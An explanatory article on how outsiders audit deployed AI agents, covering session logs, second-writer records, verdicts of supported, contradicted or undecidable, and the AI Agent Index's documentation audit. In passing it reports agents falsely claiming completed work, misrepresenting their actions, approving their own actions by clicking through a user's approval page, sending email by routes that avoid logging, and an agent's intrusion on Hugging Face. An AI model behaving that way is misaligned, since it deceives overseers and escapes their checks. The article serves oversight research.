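# External auditing of deployed AI agents: methods and evidence

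## What an external audit of an AI agent examines

An external audit of an AI agent is an examination of the agent by people outside the organisation that builds or runs it. An AI agent here means an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with limited human direction. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine, and an email agent searches a mailbox, drafts messages and sends them. Companies now sell and use such systems at scale, and they hold most of the records of what the systems do. An external auditor who wants to know how an agent behaves in use must therefore first find out who recorded what, and how long they kept the records.

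Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with a standard, a regulation or an ethical guideline. An audit is internal when an organisation's own team does it. This includes a firm whose staff check an agent it bought, because the firm runs the agent. Internal audits help developers improve a product, but outsiders rarely see the results, and Verma and colleagues note that the public does not regard these audits as independent. Audit firms, standards bodies, researchers and civil-society groups carry out external audits. In the European Union, so do notified bodies, which member states designate to assess high-risk systems.

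*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that for most agents in use today, nobody could answer these questions with confidence. Part of the difficulty is that many parties share the work.

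### One request, followed through

The employee types a request for the agent to send a customer a summary of her account. The request goes to the harness, the software around the model, which runs the model's tool calls and usually writes the log. The employer is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its tools and permissions. The harness adds the operator's standing instructions and a list of available tools, with the inputs each one accepts, and sends everything to the model provider, the company that runs the model.

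The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a single request to act or to fetch information. Here the first call would name a database tool and the customer's number. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness takes the tool's name and arguments from the reply, runs the query, and sends the provider a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the query's result. The next reply contains a call to the email tool, with a recipient, a subject line and a text. Depending on its settings, the harness may pause for the employee's confirmation. It then passes the email to the mail service and reports the outcome to the model in another request. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the employee reads that the summary has been sent.

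The table shows what each party can record. One company or person can fill several roles. Anthropic, for example, provides both the harness and the model for its coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer who runs Claude Code on a laptop is both the user and the operator.

| Step | User | Operator | Harness maker | Model provider | Service acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives the task | The request | Session log | Usage telemetry | Nothing yet | Nothing |
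| Harness calls the model | Usually nothing | Session log | Usage telemetry | The full request | Nothing |
| Model returns a tool call | Sometimes a display of it | Session log | Usage telemetry | The full reply | Nothing |
| Harness runs the tool | A confirmation prompt, if there is one | Session log, permission records | Usage telemetry | Nothing, unless the tool runs on its servers | The action itself |
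| Result goes back | The final answer | Session log | Usage telemetry | The result as the harness reports it | Nothing further |

The provider receives almost the whole conversation, but it learns what happened outside the conversation only from the harness. If a faulty harness reports a delivery that never took place, the provider's copy repeats the error. Tools that run on the provider's own servers are an exception. Anthropic, for example, executes web searches and page fetches itself, so it has direct knowledge of them. The mail service handles the real message but has no access to the prompt that led to it.

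Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this an observability gap. They illustrate it with the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent and began to reconstruct its actions. OpenAI, whose agent it was, separately discovered anomalous activity inside an evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the origin became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

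### What the parties keep

A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task. Researchers differ on where a session starts and ends, so a count of sessions means little without their definition. A session log is a step-by-step record of a session, including its prompts, tool calls and results. Telemetry is usage data that a product or service collects automatically while it runs, and it is usually less detailed than a session log.

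Claude Code produces both transcripts and telemetry. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it stores session transcripts as plain text on the user's machine, for 30 days by default. The telemetry sent to Anthropic covers matters such as latency and usage patterns, contains no code or file paths, and stops if the user opts out. Operators can also have the harness send telemetry to their own collector, though this export is off by default. When on, it produces a record for each prompt, model request, error and tool result. A further option produces traces, which link each prompt to the steps that followed. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, traces omit prompt text, tool inputs and tool content unless the operator changes more settings. An operator who kept only default traces could show an auditor when the agent used an email tool, but not whom it emailed.

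Anthropic, the provider, keeps Claude Code data for 30 days as standard for commercial customers, and for five years for consumers who let the company use their data to improve its models. Contracts can shorten this. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes arrangements under which the company stores no prompts or replies, apart from flagged content and legal holds. As of December 2026, its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, generally do not qualify for the older form of that arrangement and require 30 days' retention. If the recipient of the email complains after six weeks, the copies on the laptop and at the provider may both be gone.

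The mail service keeps its own log. For Gmail, Google's *Gmail log events* lists fields for the application that acted, the recipient, the subject line, a code computed from the contents of any attachment, and whether an agent or automated flow took the action. However, Gmail does not attach the agent's details to message-delivery events. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) introduced a log entry for each time its Gemini assistant opens a message on a user's behalf. Administrators of the organisation's mail system can search these logs, but the customer who received the email cannot.

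These records may miss some of what an agent does. When a coding agent runs a script, its session log holds the command and whatever the script printed. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for observing agents at the level of the computer system, points out that neither this log nor the final result shows what the script actually did. The log also isn't independent, because the harness that drives the agent writes it. However, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hearsay* that a harness must call a model and act on an environment, and that another party can keep a record at both points. Information can also be lost later, when people copy an agent's output into reports and support tickets without the data on how the agent produced it. Nian and colleagues conclude that in deployments with several parties, it may be that nobody holds the complete trace.

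### Three kinds of question

An external audit can examine what a developer says about an agent, what the agent is configured to do, and what it did. A documentation audit covers the first, using only what developers publish or tell the auditor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 agents without testing how any of them behaved. To learn what an agent is configured to do, an auditor examines its tool list, its permissions and any approval steps, often in files that the operator controls. Finding out what the agent did requires evidence from actual runs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the actions that settings make available to an agent from the actions it took, which only the record of a run can establish.

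A vendor may promise in its documentation that a person approves every email to a customer, but the operator may have turned the approval step off. Even if the step is on, it may cover only the email tool, while the agent can also send email by running a script from the command line. The configuration file also doesn't show which emails were actually sent.

Evidence of an agent's conduct can come from session logs, telemetry and field studies. Session logs show single runs in detail. Telemetry covers many runs at once, and a company that holds it can study use across its customers, as Anthropic has done. Field studies use surveys, interviews, observation or trials to examine agents that real people use in real work. They can capture what the logs lack, such as whether an employee read a draft before clicking to confirm. When there are several records of one action, how far an auditor can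 rely on each depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, three logs relate to a single email, one each from the agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail.

Developers test their models before release, but even a thorough test does not settle how a deployed agent will behave, because an operator may change the harness, tools, permissions and instructions used in the test. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a model that does well on a benchmark but is deployed in a harness that grants credentials too broadly, and one that produces an excellent plan but whose checkpoint comes after an irreversible step. The model is not at fault in either case, so a test of the model would not find the problem. Benchmarks that score only the end result can also miss unwanted actions along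 the way. *AgentSpy* notes that a run can pass every check while the agent also does things unrelated to its task.

Inspecting the code in advance can reveal more. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a scan might show that the email tool writes no structured log, or that a query on customer records has no place for an approval. These gaps are good reasons to worry about a later audit, but they do not prove that the agent will break a rule.

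Audits still need tests. Shi and DiFranzo regard them as necessary for measuring planning, tool choice and instruction following, and records of use cover only situations that have already arisen. An agent that has sent a thousand harmless emails may never have received a message with hostile instructions hidden in it, but a tester can write one.

### The 2024 proposal for visibility

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that tests before deployment do not account for what users and companies do afterwards, when they fine-tune a model, connect it to outside services or structure calls to it so that it pursues goals better. Two instances of the same system can also have different tools and prompts. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governing agents requires visibility, meaning information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assess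 three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and may also show which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a booking site. It can include an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the tools this instance of the agent can use, and the people involved in deploying it, among other details. A bank could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier.

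Real-time monitoring means screening activity as it happens, usually automatically. For example, the company might suspend an unusually large payment until the user approves it. This doesn't require storing the activity, which matters to business customers with secrets to protect. But it catches only what a system can recognise immediately, so it works best for enforcing clear rules. Activity logs are used for the slower work of tracing a harm to its source. They record selected inputs and outputs, at a level of detail that depends on the risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that some logs may have to be kept long after the agent is no longer in use, because its effects can surface late.

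The proposal also considers who could keep such logs, focusing on the deployer, the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users. The deployer can generally access all of the system's outputs, while a tool provider can access only those that concern its tool. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to be better for understanding the agent as a whole and the tool provider's log to be better for understanding the tool's effects. However, they use "deployer" for both a company that runs a complete agent and one that serves only the underlying model. Chocron and colleagues are more precise in later work, saying that a company that only answers model calls sees neither the agent's runtime nor its external actions.

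Some agents have no deployer, because a user can download a model and run it on private hardware. For these agents, Chan and colleagues look to the companies that rent out computing power and to the services that agents need to use, which could require an identifier for access. They concede that an agent might avoid this requirement by using a website as a human visitor would.

They acknowledge that if people delegate a wide range of activities to agents, records of those agents would reveal nearly everything the people do, and a few companies or a government could abuse them. To reduce this risk, they propose giving each party only the detail and the records its purpose requires, and releasing identifiable logs only to those who show a compelling need. They do not call for immediate adoption of the three measures, and ask for more research on all of them.

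That research has been slow to turn into practice. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support identifiers and to work with developers to understand how agents behave. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observed that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, but found that visibility was still limited. Nian and colleagues place the 2024 proposal among the work closest to their own, but note that it outlines mechanisms without implementing an end-to-end audit system. Gmail uses a modest identifier, a field for actions by an agent. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) still presents identifiers, monitoring and logs as a need, and describes audit blind spots as common in current deployments.

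## When evidence settles a claim about an agent

Even with every log an agent leaves behind, an auditor could not check the claim "our agent is safe", because it doesn't specify a rule the agent must follow, the actions that count, or a record that could prove it wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from the claim rather than the logs. They call a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the decision rule, all before anyone reaches a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

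Fixing all this in advance prevents either side from adjusting the test to suit the result. Otherwise, an operator who has already seen the logs might decide that a click in a chat window counts as approval. Naming the writer of each record lets the auditor judge how far to trust it.

Published claims about AI often lack this kind of detail. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about foundation models from 12 model creators and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation context. Checking a claim about a deployed agent also depends on records that its operator may never have kept.

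### The conditions for each verdict

Many claims about agents take the form "every action of this kind met this policy". For these, Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
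- **Supported:** there is evidence of coverage, meaning that the records captured every action within scope, and each of those actions conforms to the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence meets neither set of conditions. The auditor must then name the missing record.

Other kinds of claim need their own rules. For example, to check the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor compares the identifiers of the model, tool definitions and controls in the run records with those in force.

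The idea of an undecidable verdict is older than AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking organisations' logs against privacy rules. It treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as the log allows, and outputs a "residual policy" of what remains to be checked. Some unknowns require human judgement. For instance, US health-privacy law lets a hospital give a dead patient's data to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, and a log can't establish what the hospital believed. Garg and colleagues estimated that software could settle every condition in only 17 of that law's 84 clauses on transmitting data, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

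Policies for agents have the same limit. Software can check whether an email had approval, but according to Zhao and colleagues, the records can't show whether an agent followed a rule such as "discloses no identifying information."

Nian and colleagues had already classified single actions by agents as comply, violate or undecidable. They proved that if a log's format omits a field that a policy depends on, the policy is undecidable however many events the log contains. Zhao and colleagues extend the three outcomes to claims about many actions. These claims require evidence of coverage, because an auditor can't use a verdict on one email to judge emails they have never seen.

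### One claim in five evidence states

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a constructed example in which a firm has an agent that can read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

Besides the agent's own log, two systems keep records. An authorisation server issues permissions, called grants, and logs them. A mail gateway carries the firm's external email and logs each delivery. For each attachment, it also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Both are second writers, meaning parties or processes outside the harness that keep their own record of the same actions.

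The firm's statement names no policy, period or record, so Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as follows.

| Element | Entry for the email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before sending. |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
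| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorisation server), delivery log (the mail gateway, which every external email must pass) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, applied to P-7. The gateway log, if complete for March, is the evidence of coverage. |

The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in a single batch. Even if the evidence supported the new claim, the firm could not fairly advertise that a person approves every external email.

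In **State A**, the auditor has only a configuration file with the agent's tool list and approval settings. An approval step is configured, but the email tool doesn't restrict the recipient's domain, so the agent can email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The file doesn't record emails, so the auditor can't settle the claim about March from it.

In **State B**, the auditor now has logs and finds three matching records for an email labelled tx-19. The agent's log names a grant. The server's log shows that a user approved this grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway's log shows that it delivered the email to that recipient at 10:02:15 and independently computed the same hash. This email met P-7, but the March claim remains open until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

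**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. Its log entry, tx-23, includes a confirmation from the chat interface under the user's account, but no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the attachment hashes match. The server's log contains no grant that covers the email. If that log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one, the email violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim.

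P-7 requires a grant from the server. The apparent click on "confirm" does not satisfy P-7, because it exists only in a record that the agent's own interface wrote. Under a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), such confirmations likewise do not count as authorisation unless they are tied to a grant. The verdict does not settle what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

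**State D: a lost log.** For another email, tx-31, the agent log contains neither a grant nor the identifier that would link the entry to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. No surviving record shows an approval, but there may have been one, so reporting a violation would be an error. The finding for this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

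In **State E**, the agent log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant, so if the agent sent this email, it broke the policy. Without a record of the sender, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, the finding is undecidable. The log is signed, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later would break the chain. The log passes verification, but this doesn't rule out that the operator rewrote the whole chain and signed it again, because nobody outside the firm holds an earlier copy to compare.

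The overall verdict on the March claim is "contradicted" solely because of one email, tx-23. If the agent had never sent it, the claim would still lack support until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant.

### Two histories, one set of records

State E suggests that no amount of checking can make an agent's own log sufficient. Zhao and colleagues prove this by assuming that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it did not take. They also assume that second writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party cannot alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

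Suppose in one possible history the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In another, it sends the same two emails and a third without a grant, which it leaves out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, but the claim that every email had a grant is true only in the first.

A rule that uses only this log must give the same answer for both histories, because the log is identical. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". More sophisticated analysis of the log cannot change this.

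The coverage condition follows from this argument. If, whatever happened in March, the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any second writer's record, then no sound rule can support the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only recorded entries and the missing email was never recorded. Even a copy of the chain held by an outsider would reveal only later changes to those entries.

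The authorisation condition applies the same reasoning to approvals. If the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, a second writer's record must show approval of both. A grant log that recorded only "one email approved" would be the same whether the person had approved a message to the firm's lawyer or one to a journalist. Each email need not be approved separately, because a grant for a defined batch can also be checked. Zhao and colleagues warn that approving actions one by one may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny.

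The gateway's log resolves the ambiguity about the third email, because it contains an entry for that email in the second history but not in the first. The entry proves that the email was sent, but the auditor also needs a complete grant log to show that nobody approved it.

### Why contradiction is easier than support

A single violation disproves a claim that the agent complied in every action. Once the records show that the agent sent tx-23 and that no grant covered it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records, however many other emails are missing. If P-7 had instead banned all email to journalists, an auditor could show a violation without a complete log of approvals, using only an authentic record that the agent had sent one such email.

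To support the claim, the auditor must rule out violations that nobody recorded. The gateway's log is enough for this only if the agent has no way around the gateway. An agent that can also use a web browser might upload the attachment to a file-sharing site or send it from a private webmail account. The log would then miss the disclosure, even if it recorded everything that passed through the gateway. In the example, the claim simply states that every external email must pass through the gateway. An auditor would have to verify this separately, for instance by examining the firm's network settings.

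This asymmetry can reward poor record-keeping. A firm that loses its grant log may get a finding of "undecidable" where a complete log could have led to "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the record doesn't settle a claim. *Operational Identity (2026)*, which proposes a different kind of audit with a similar third verdict, says auditors must report that verdict separately from a pass. Privacy, security, trade secrets and restricted access frequently make a system impossible to examine, and reporting such cases together with passes would make the system look compliant. A buyer who sees "no violations found" should therefore ask how many emails the auditor found undecidable.

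### How realistic the assumptions are

Whether the evidence settles the claim depends largely on the assumption that second writers are accurate. In the example, the firm owns the gateway and the authorisation server, and its own IT and identity teams export the logs. They are independent of the agent and its team, but not of the firm that made the claim. If management wanted to hide tx-23, it could tell IT to remove a line from the export. An external auditor could reduce this risk by collecting the logs directly, or by checking some deliveries with the recipients.

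Honest systems can also produce conflicting records, for example because of a wrong clock or a failed migration. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues addressed this problem in *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (2012). Zhao and colleagues treat unresolved evidence as grounds for calling a claim "undecidable", but they don't explain how an auditor should resolve a conflict between two second writers.

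Another assumption of the model is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. This could fail if an agent controls the browser where its user is signed in, because the agent might click through the approval page itself. The IETF draft describes a safer arrangement, in which the authorisation server sends a request to the user's phone.

Agents often claim work they have not done, which seems at first to undermine the assumption that the audited party never invents actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026),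 a study of failures in delegated work, 679 user-reported cases (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting the actions it had performed.

However, these findings concern what the model writes to the user, and the harness usually writes the session log. Smyth and colleagues caught the false claims by comparing them with the recorded tool calls. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made a similar comparison for 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the logged actions. The assumption is therefore much safer for a log the harness generates automatically than for an activity report the model writes. Even a harness can record an event that didn't happen, through either a fault or deliberate falsification, as in experiments by Dai and colleagues.

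The finding on tx-23 is less secure if invented entries are possible. The gateway proves that someone sent the email from the agent's account, but State E showed that people may use this account too. Only the agent's own log attributes tx-23 to the agent. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each message, which would make attribution independent of the agent's log.

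The proofs that support is impossible would still hold without the assumptions that gateways are accurate and that no entries are invented. Dropping these assumptions only increases the number of histories that fit the same records, which makes it harder to reach a firm verdict.

Zhao and colleagues state that they did not test the method. They constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. They outline a test in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole logs, or shorten a log and sign it again. The researchers would count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false findings of "contradicted", and time each check. Until someone runs this test, nobody will know how often an ordinary claim about a real agent would end as undecidable, or what it would cost a firm to keep records good enough to avoid that.

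A related experiment illustrates how little an auditor can learn from a record's form alone. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) builds on the result about omitted entries and studies records of decisions, such as accepting an item into a dataset. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three synthetic records, each with a single defect. An automated format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. Brandes designed further checks, but a false record can pass them all because its truth depends on something outside the record.

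### Lessons from financial auditing

Zhao and colleagues adapted their four elements from the rules of assurance, the profession of checking other people's statements against evidence. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a practitioner must establish before accepting an engagement that the criteria are suitable and that the necessary evidence should be obtainable. A practitioner who expects a client's restrictions to prevent any conclusion must normally decline. An auditor of agents could likewise refuse to examine a claim if the operator will not release the relevant records.

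Financial auditors also distinguish occurrence from completeness. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the record includes every event it should. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that the two tests run in opposite directions. To test whether recorded sales occurred, an auditor picks entries from the ledger and traces them back to orders and dispatch notes. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customer orders and looks for each one in the ledger.

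Testing occurrence for the agent means taking emails from its log and looking for them at the gateway. Testing completeness means taking deliveries from the gateway and looking for them in the agent's log. In State E, the three logged emails could all pass the occurrence test, and an auditor who ran only that test would miss the fourth. A company's sales usually leave traces with customers and banks, but an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log unless someone has arranged for a second writer to record them.

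Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out materiality, sampling and auditor independence. Materiality is whether an error is important enough to matter. The IAASB requires practitioners to consider it when they plan their work and when they evaluate the result. In the email example, one unapproved message contradicts the claim, no matter how many emails the agent sent that month or how sensitive the attachment was. A firm could instead claim that at least 99% of emails had approval, but that claim would need a different decision rule, and the auditor would also need to know how many emails the agent sent.

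Sampling would make large audits practical. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen emails and finds no violation, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all the emails broke the policy, because at a rate of 1% or more, the chance of drawing 300 clean emails would be below 5%. This falls short of "supported", which requires every email to conform. A sample drawn from the agent's log also misses any email that the log omits.

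Professional auditors accept some risk of error. For what the IAASB calls reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, they accept a higher risk and report only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. The proof by Zhao and colleagues uses a stricter standard, under which a sound rule may never be wrong. An auditor who had tested a harness thousands of times without finding a missing entry would have good reason to think its log is probably complete. The proof rules out only certainty based on the log alone. It does not establish how much confidence a buyer or regulator should accept.

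The auditor's independence is separate from the independence of the records. The IAASB bars practitioners from accepting an engagement if they have reason to believe they will not meet the relevant ethical requirements, including independence. Zhao and colleagues specify who writes the evidence but not who judges it. The firm in the example could therefore use their method for an internal audit, filling in the worksheet, comparing the three logs and announcing the verdict itself.

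## Audits of public documentation

In a documentation audit, the auditor reads what developers publish about their agents, asks the same questions about every product, and records which questions have a public answer. Few outsiders can obtain a firm's delivery logs or its record of approvals, but anyone can read public documentation without the company's permission. Other people can also check the auditor's sources.

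The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the most detailed audit of this kind for agents. They released it in February 2026 and had revised several of its counts by May.

### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, which agents were the most significant, and got 95 candidates. They compared the list with other catalogues, consulted two experts on the Chinese market, and kept the agents that met three sets of criteria on 31 December 2025.

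| Set | Required | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | All four | Does most of a task itself, though the user may decide critical points; pursues a high-level goal with at least three tool calls of its own; can write to a computer and choose its tools; copes with vague instructions and new tasks |
| Impact | At least one | 10,000 online searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to certain industry groups, indexes or safety pledges |
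| Practicality | All three | Open to the public; usable without software engineering; general purpose |

The last criterion excludes agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code qualifies because it can do general tasks by writing and running code. Agents that companies use only internally are also excluded, and Staufer and colleagues note that these are much more opaque.

The remaining 30 agents fall into three types. Twelve are chat applications with tools. Five are browser agents, which mostly click and type on web pages or operate a phone or computer directly. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for their own work.

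The 30 agents in the AI Agent Index are prominent products, not a random sample, so a finding about "25 of 30 agents" can't be extended to the whole market with a margin of error. Smaller agents may be documented better or worse. The 30 agents are also not independent of each other. The index's front page lists five products from OpenAI, three from Google, two from Anthropic and two from Perplexity, so four companies account for 12 of the 30. One company's publication policy can therefore determine whether the same information is available for several agents. Staufer and colleagues report that only half of agent developers publish a safety or trust framework, but this figure is based on 15 of 30 agents, which come from 22 developers.

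### How the auditors filled in 1,350 fields

Each of the 30 agents has 45 fields, for a total of 1,350. Four of each agent's fields record why it qualified, such as its search volume. The others range from price and legal entity to stop controls, and eight concern safety. Seven of the paper's authors filled in the fields. They divided the work by category of field rather than by agent, to keep each field consistent across all 30 products.

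The researchers used product documentation, company websites, help pages, demonstration videos, papers and governance documents, and archived every web page they linked to. Where possible, they opened accounts and looked at the interfaces. They ran no tests, not even to check how agents identify themselves to websites. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but did not analyse the code.

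A second annotator reviewed every entry and disagreed with the first on 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%). They settled these cases by discussion. The low rate is limited evidence of accuracy, because someone reviewing an existing entry will probably disagree with it less often than someone filling in the field from scratch. Staufer and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on each field, and a person then compared its answer with the original and verified the sources.

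Staufer and colleagues also sent the companies a link to the draft entries on 12 December 2025 and invited corrections by 11 January. Although 23% of the companies responded in some form, substantive comments covered only 4 of the 30 agents. Because Staufer and colleagues had promised to keep the correspondence confidential, readers generally can't tell whether a company checked its entry, and a company's failure to respond doesn't confirm that its entry is accurate.

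### What was missing

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), but these include fields that could hardly be empty, such as the product's name. For the eight safety fields, they found no information for 135 of 240 entries (56%).

| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
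| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |

The order of the last two types could easily change, because there are only five browser agents and a single field changes their share by 2.5 percentage points. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 64% for browser agents, 63% for enterprise agents and 198 empty fields in total. Quotations of the Index should therefore give the version. Chat agents have a lower share than the other two types in both versions.

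Of the 30 agents, 25 had developers who disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and they list documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Code may be one of the remaining four, because its entry cites an outside benchmark for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

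The count of system cards is also inconsistent. A system card is a formal document on a system's safety and evaluation, and most cover a model, not an agent built on it. In their main findings, Staufer and colleagues count four agent-specific cards, for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The difference may come from how strictly one reads "agent-specific". The safety evaluations in Claude Code's entry come from the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents. Under the annotators' guidelines, tests of a model alone don't count unless "properly contextualized", and people could reasonably disagree about whether that section qualifies. No product named Gemini 2.5 Computer Use appears in the list of 30 systems. Agent-specific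 cards are rare on either count, but the figure of four out of 30 is approximate.

Companies tell the public more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. Developers have published capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents, often without any safety evaluation. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general frameworks but only selectively disclose the evidence needed to assess a risk.

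Some of the other fields matter for investigating incidents. Ten agents show the user a detailed trace of their actions, and six show only summarised reasoning without detailed tool calls. For many enterprise agents, it is unclear from the public documents whether an operator can monitor individual runs. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run autonomously have none. Twenty-one agents have no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI, although outsiders can measure for themselves how an agent identifies itself to a website.

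### "None found" and "none"

An empty field could mean that a company does nothing, or that it does something and hasn't published it. To separate these cases, Staufer and colleagues use two codes in the Index: "None" for confirmed absence and "None found" when they found no public information. For example, the entry is "None" if a company states that its agent has no sandbox (a confined environment that limits what the agent can reach), and "None found" if the company never mentions sandboxing.

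The distinction between "None" and "None found" is less clear in practice. Annotators were instructed to write "None found" when they were confident that information did not exist, and "UNSURE" when it might exist somewhere. That requires a judgement about whether the information exists, whereas the main text defines "None found" only as the result of a search. Staufer and colleagues also use a single colour, labelled "None / None found", for both codes in the chart behind the figure of 227, so readers have to go through the individual entries to separate confirmed absences from searches that found nothing.

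The AI Agent Index's entry on *watsonx Orchestrate*, IBM's platform for building business agents, is an example of an audit of public documentation. Six of the eight safety fields read "None found": sandboxing, types of risk evaluated, internal evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks and known incidents. The field on guardrails, measures meant to block harmful actions, quotes IBM's statement that they "are enforced automatically". The field on reporting vulnerabilities links to a company-wide page. A buyer can't learn from either of these two fields how an agent built on the platform behaves.

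The annotator wrote that there "doesn't seem to be an option" to stop the agent once it is running. This was an impression, which a customer with a running agent could probably check in minutes. In the paper, Staufer and colleagues more carefully report that no stop option is *documented*.

The Index treats "None found" in the field for known incidents as missing information, like an absent safety evaluation, even though it can mean that nobody has reported a security problem, which may be good news. An agent with a published incident therefore has one gap fewer than an otherwise identical agent without one. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and its entry for known incidents concerns a cyber-espionage campaign that used it.

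### How many agents were tested?

Developers published internal safety results for five of the 30 agents. Some of the other 25 may also have been tested, since a company can run tests without publishing the results.

Five of the 30 agents in the index have published test results, and the developers of the other 25 are silent. The share of agents that were tested is therefore between 17%, if none of the silent developers ran a test, and 100%, if all of them did.

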